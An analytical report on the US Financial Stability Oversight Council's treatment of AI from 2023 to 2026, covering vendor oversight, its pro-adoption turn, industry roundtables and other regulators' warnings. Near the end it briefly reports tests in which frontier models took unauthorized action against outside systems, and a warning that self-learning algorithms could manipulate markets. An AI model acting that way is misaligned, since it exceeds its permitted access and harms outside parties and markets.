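The council held a conference on AI and financial stability with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in June 2024. Yellen spoke there about risks to the financial system as a whole. She cited opaque models and weak risk management, which the 2023 report had also listed, and added the small number of vendors and the connections that form when many firms rely on the same data and models.

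That month the Treasury asked the public how financial firms were using AI and what risks they saw. Many respondents said that generative AI was creating new uses and new risks, and that firms were cautious about letting it deal with customers, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*. They also pointed out that banks and nonbanks face different supervision when they use AI, and that smaller firms have fewer resources and depend more on vendors. Such a consultation can show what worries the industry, but it can't measure how many firms use a particular model, because nobody has to reply.

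The council approved its next annual report on 6 December 2024, again unanimously. The law firm BakerHostetler counted 14 vulnerabilities in the report, and its summary covered AI and cybersecurity together. In a statement published by the OCC, Michael Hsu, the acting Comptroller of the Currency, listed AI with digital assets and climate among the risks the report covered. The ABA Banking Journal reported that the council also cited vendors as a potential threat because of their "critical role" in delivering financial services. This was the last report organized around vulnerabilities.

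### Who may examine a vendor?

Since at least 2018, the council had been asking Congress to let two more regulators examine the vendors of the firms they oversee. These were the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Without this power, a regulator can question a firm about its vendor but cannot send examiners to the vendor itself. The federal banking agencies can already examine many of the services that outside companies perform for banks, under a 1962 law. The NCUA was given a similar power to prepare for the year 2000 computer problem, but it expired at the end of 2001.

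In 2018 the council recommended legislation to give the banking agencies, the FHFA and the NCUA adequate powers to examine vendors and enforce standards. Its 2019 report named the FHFA, the NCUA and "other relevant agencies", and Markets Media reported the same list in 2024. In December 2025 the council asked for these powers only for the FHFA. It explained in an endnote that the NCUA had determined it "may have sufficient authority" to monitor vendor risks through information-sharing agreements.

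That is a weak reason to drop the request. Such agreements may give the NCUA useful information, but they don't by themselves let its examiners inspect a vendor or order it to fix a problem. The council observed in the same report that community banks and small firms have less power to negotiate with vendors and fewer resources to check on them. Most credit unions are small too, so they have particular reason to want a regulator that can check vendors for them.

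Even if Congress had granted every request, regulators would mainly have gained the power to examine a vendor's services to the firms they oversee. But examiners could have used that power to find out whether many institutions depended on the same model.

### What naming AI changed

Supporters of the council's approach can point to what followed within a year: a conference, a public consultation, a Treasury report and a second annual report that covered AI. Members with very different responsibilities had agreed that AI deserved their attention. Staff at any of their agencies could now cite the council when asking for time or money to work on it.

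It is hard to tell how much of this the council caused. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required the Treasury to report on AI and cybersecurity in finance. Insurance Journal's *US Regulators Add Artificial Intelligence to Potential Financial System Risks* (2023) noted that the SEC was also examining how firms used AI. The SEC had proposed a rule in July 2023 on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive technology, and withdrew it in 2025.

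The council's 2023 recommendations on AI were not binding. The council recommended "monitoring the rapid developments in AI" and asked financial firms and regulators to build expertise, but it set no deadline and gave no agency a particular task. It noted that existing rules on risk management and fair lending might already apply to AI, so a bank that used AI to approve loans had the same legal duties as before. Orrick's *FSOC report highlights AI, climate, banking, and fintech risks; CFPB comments* (2023) quotes a statement by Rohit Chopra, who sat on the council as director of the CFPB. He said it was "not enough to draft reports" on cloud computing and AI, and that regulators also had to act.

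The council had little data to act on. Its 2023 section on AI contains no figures on how many firms used AI, what decisions they used it for, or which vendors supplied it. Two years later the Financial Stability Board still found dependence on vendors and correlated markets "particularly difficult to monitor", partly because data were scarce. The council could have started by having the Office of Financial Research survey the largest financial companies about the models and vendors they relied on, but it did not recommend this in 2023.

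## Promoting AI while monitoring it, since 2025

On 11 December 2025 the council approved an annual report that was no longer organized around vulnerabilities. AI was one of its four priorities, covered in a section titled "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Promote Financial Stability". The council still planned to monitor the risks of AI, but it now also wanted financial firms and their regulators to use AI more.

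### Growth as part of stability

Bessent argued in his opening letter that the traditional search for weaknesses that could interrupt credit or payments in a crisis was important but not enough. When incomes grow, debts shrink relative to earnings and more borrowers repay. Regulators who slow growth can therefore weaken the system they want to protect, and he thought they rarely considered the combined burden of their rules. He also included economic security, meaning secure domestic production and reliable access to foreign resources, because falling living standards can also cause financial trouble.

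The argument about debt works only if incomes grow faster than debts. A household that earns $80,000 and owes $100,000 has debts worth 125 percent of its income. If its income grows by 4 percent a year for five years and its debt stays the same, the ratio falls to 103 percent, but if its debt grows as fast as its income, the ratio doesn't change. Bessent wrote of "sustainable" growth, so he could reply that he didn't mean a boom built on borrowing. But regulators often can't tell whether growth is sustainable until the boom ends, and a company that borrows to invest in AI takes on the debt before it knows how much it will earn.

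The other three priorities were the market for US government debt, cybersecurity, and bank regulation. The council made recommendations on all four. It also reviewed ten other markets and types of institution, from commercial real estate to insurers, but recommended only continued monitoring for them. The total of 14 topics matched the number of vulnerabilities BakerHostetler had counted a year earlier. The council no longer included climate, but it kept monitoring most of the same markets under a different heading.

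### Benefits and risks in the 2025 report

FSOC put global corporate investment in AI at $252 billion in 2024. It cited estimates that generative AI raises individual workers' productivity by 12 to 56 percent and could improve the quality of their work by 40 percent. These figures appear to come from experiments published in 2023. In one, consultants at Boston Consulting Group completed 12 percent more tasks with GPT-4. In another, programmers finished an assignment 56 percent faster with GitHub's coding assistant. Both experiments used models far weaker than today's, but they measured selected tasks, and a gain on one task does not carry over in full to a company's output. FSOC reported only the gains, leaving out the consultants' results on a problem that the researchers had chosen because AI was likely to get it wrong. Consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve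 it correctly.

The council also described what AI could do for finance. Lenders can use it to assess applicants with little credit record from their cash-flow history, and insurers can use it to process claims automatically. Regulators can use AI too. One member agency used machine learning to find errors in firms' filings, which cut the time its staff spent on manual checks. Another member, the Treasury, used AI in fraud detection that prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in improper payments. In 2024, the Treasury attributed about $1 billion of that total to machine learning.

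The main passage on risk is two sentences long and covers misuse by malicious actors, threats to national security and cybersecurity, and "other unanticipated risks". Financial firms are asked to monitor their exposure to AI companies, whose valuations depend on strong future earnings. Council members are to monitor AI's effects on financial firms, jobs, the wider economy and household finances.

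This is broader than the 2023 report in one respect, because a collapse in the value of AI companies, or a wave of job losses, could hurt many lenders at once, including those that use no AI. But the council left out most of what it had written in 2023 about problems with the models themselves, such as results that are hard to explain, convincing errors and bias against borrowers. It did acknowledge that small banks often have to buy AI from vendors and don't fully control what they buy.

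The council recommended that member agencies use its new AI Working Group and encourage the firms they regulate to adopt AI responsibly. It also supported continued cooperation with industry and foreign regulators, but set no deadlines for any of these steps. At the December meeting, Bessent went further and encouraged agencies to eliminate regulations that might discourage firms from experimenting with AI. According to FSOC's minutes, he warned that "a short-sighted focus on safety at all costs" could keep the financial sector from using the technology fully.

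### The AI Working Group

Christina Skinner, the Treasury official responsible for the council's work, described three tasks for the group:

- help member agencies use AI to supervise and regulate more effectively
- identify regulations that hinder financial firms' responsible use of AI
- assess what AI investment and adoption mean for financial stability

Skinner described the third task more specifically than the annual report did. She wanted the group to consider a possible mismatch between investment and adoption, which would arise if companies built more data centers than their customers would pay for. She also listed market integrity, jobs, and dependence on credit, energy and supply chains.

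Giving one group all three tasks makes some sense, since staff who use AI themselves should be better at judging how banks use it. But the group depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it, and a bank has much more reason to report a rule that gets in its way than to volunteer that its own model has been making mistakes.

### Four roundtables with industry

The council and the Treasury's AI Transformation Office, which promotes AI within the department, held four roundtables between March and May 2026. Banking Exchange's *FSOC and Treasury Launch AI Innovation Series* quotes Skinner calling AI adoption "critical to America's financial stability and a precondition to economic growth". The claim about growth is too strong, since economies grew for a long time without AI.

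Senior leaders from banks, asset managers, insurers, financial market utilities and technology firms took part, along with regulators, according to the summaries in the U.S. Treasury's *AI Innovation Series* (2026). The original plan, in Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*, also mentioned "specialized experts". None of the four summaries lists consumer groups, labor unions or independent researchers.

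| Date and topic | Keynote speaker | What participants asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March: strategy and governance | Paul Atkins, SEC | Updated rules on models and vendors; examiners who encourage innovation; confidential incident reports without punishment |
| 7 April: value and efficiency | None listed | Flexible rules; federal consistency; a sandbox for sharing data and testing AI tools |
| 27 April: cybersecurity and risk management | Michelle Bowman, Federal Reserve | Consistent incident reporting; clearer duties for vendors' own suppliers; legal protection for sharing data on fraud |
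| 19 May: financial stability and economic security | Jonathan Gould, Comptroller of the Currency | Standards for AI no stricter than for people; credit from supervisors for using AI well; more time to report problems that AI uncovers |

Participants at the March session argued that a firm's failure to adopt AI could itself threaten financial stability. The case is strongest in cybersecurity and fraud prevention, where criminals already use AI and a bank without it may respond too slowly. It is weaker for uses that mainly save money, since a bank that drafts its credit memos by hand may lose business to competitors without threatening financial stability.

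The hardest technical problem they raised was how to check the models. To validate a traditional lending model, a bank can feed it old applications and compare its predictions with what borrowers did. When a generative model writes a credit memo, there is no single correct memo to compare it with, and the vendor may change the model at any time. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, are also hard to check. If a person must approve every step, the agent saves little time, but if nobody does, one mistake can lead to many others. Firms told the U.S. Treasury that they were turning to risk limits, scenario tests and real-time monitoring, sometimes by other AI agents. Monitoring by another agent is less reliable if both run on the same underlying model, because they may miss the same mistakes.

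Federal banking regulators had recently revised their guidance on model risk, but according to the U.S. Treasury, Gould noted in May that they did not intend it to apply to generative or agentic AI. Banks therefore don't have to put these systems through tests designed for simpler models. They still have a general duty to manage risk, but no specific guidance on the systems they found hardest to check.

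A regulator concerned with the whole financial system has reason to treat AI models differently from people, even if the request to hold AI to no stricter a standard sounds fair for a single decision. Lenders that share a model make the same mistakes, whereas loan officers' mistakes vary from person to person.

Several firms also told the U.S. Treasury that vendors may add AI to their products without notifying the banks that use them. A survey of banks would therefore underestimate how much they depend on AI, and regulators would have to question the vendors too.

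In the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026), issued on 24 June, Bessent concluded from the series that the countries that used AI most effectively would "shape the next era of growth". Skinner said in the same document that outdated regulations could threaten financial stability by making firms too cautious about new technology. The council and the AI Transformation Office were to turn the discussions into policy recommendations on removing barriers to innovation.

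### The council's meetings in 2026

Treasury staff briefed the council in March on the implications of rising investment in AI, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on March 25, 2026* (2026). On 15 July they presented the working group's activities and the results of the roundtables. The quarterly review of financial stability that day also covered supply chains, cybersecurity, and the effects of AI on jobs and capital markets, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026).

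The quarterly review on 29 September included "financial and technological innovation", but AI was not a separate item. Treasury staff judged the financial system resilient and "poised to support economic growth", according to Newsroom America. Neither the July nor the September account mentions policy recommendations based on the roundtables.

Staff were planning the 2026 annual report in July. The council does not appear to have published it as of early December 2026, which is not unusual, since it approved the previous three between 6 and 14 December. The 2025 report therefore remains the council's latest full statement on AI, and it predates much of what worried other regulators in 2026.

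### What other regulators warned about

In late August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, calling cyber risk from the most advanced AI models the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) links the warning to tests at several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which models took unauthorized action against outside computer systems. Bailey asked firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption at many companies or at technology suppliers they share. In June, the board had called on financial institutions to create safeguards against AI risks (PYMNTS, *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board*, 2026).

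The council's position on cybersecurity is closer to Bailey's than its enthusiasm for AI might suggest. It made cyber risk a priority in 2025 and set up a separate workstream to prepare for attacks and failures at critical suppliers. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that Bessent's concern about AI grew partly out of warnings about the systems that move money between banks. Members of both parties pressed him about AI at a House hearing in September, as Williams (2026) reported in *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*.

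Regulators also worried about how companies were paying for AI. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who does not sit on the council, gave a speech on AI and financial stability in Milan on 16 November. He said AI companies had more than $3 trillion in obligations outside their balance sheets, and that these had grown faster than recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). The Financial Stability Board, which met in Basel that day and the next, warned that borrowers could struggle to repay if AI earnings or valuations fell short, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026).

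Suppose a technology company agrees to rent a data center for 15 years once it is finished. A developer borrows $10 billion to build it, mostly from private credit funds, and the funds borrow some of that money from banks. Until the lease begins, the technology company's balance sheet may show no debt for this large commitment. The banks' records show loans to investment funds, not to a data center. If demand for AI is lower than expected and the technology company cannot pay its rent, the losses may reach banks whose supervisors did not know the banks were exposed.

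Federal Reserve officials have acknowledged that existing data may miss banks' indirect exposure to AI, data centers and private credit funds, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026). Pettit relied on typical loan values when he reassured the council in March that banks were well protected against losses on private credit. A half-finished data center, or one full of aging chips, might lose far more of its value than a typical borrower's business.

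Barr also warned that traders relying on AI could behave like a herd, that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, and that AI agents acting for bank customers could speed up a bank run (Reuters, *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 2026). Days earlier, the Federal Reserve had reported that 87 percent of the contacts in its latest survey considered AI a salient risk to the financial system, though this figure doesn't measure how likely any of these events are.

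The evidence for an agent-driven bank run is thin so far. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, points to technical hurdles and to depositors' habit of leaving their money where it is. Even without AI, runs can be very fast. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits, on one day in March 2023. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave. Agents could let ordinary households withdraw money just as fast, but households whose deposits are insured have little to fear from a bank failure. The more likely problem is agents that keep moving savings to whichever bank pays the most interest, which would raise banks' costs even if nobody panicked.

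### The dispute over the new direction

A month before the 2025 report, Barr feared that the United States would "let that pendulum swing too far and lower our guardrails", according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI* (2025). He was speaking about American finance in general, not the council, but the same worry is behind much criticism of the new approach. A critic could point to the council's two sentences on AI risk, or to its chair asking agencies to remove rules before his own working group has reported on the dangers.

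Bessent has replied that the old reports described nearly every major market and sector as a vulnerability. In *Statement from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*, his testimony on the 2025 report, he told the Senate Banking Committee that the council was "tuning out the white noise". He also rejected the goal of a financial system without risk, which he compared to "the stability of the graveyard". Atkins told the council in December that the focus on growth would not reduce its monitoring.

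Bessent has a point about the old reports, because the council's 2022 warning about interest rates might have been harder to miss in a shorter one. But the need for brevity doesn't explain the treatment of AI. The council chose AI as one of its four most important subjects and gave it about two and a half pages, enough to discuss opaque models or shared vendors. It used most of them to describe AI's benefits and the government's efforts to promote adoption.

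At the December meeting, Lise Kruse, the North Dakota banking regulator who represents state supervisors on the council, suggested basic risk-management expectations that would apply whatever technology a firm used. She thought these could bring consistency without holding back innovation. Industry participants at the roundtables also asked for clear, technology-neutral rules, so there may be less disagreement about the form of regulation than about how strict it should be.

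Outsiders cannot easily judge how much monitoring the council is doing. The staff briefings on AI in March and July were closed, and the Treasury's summaries list the topics but not the findings. The working group may have studied the risks of AI investment in detail, but its most visible work so far has been four roundtables on how to encourage adoption.
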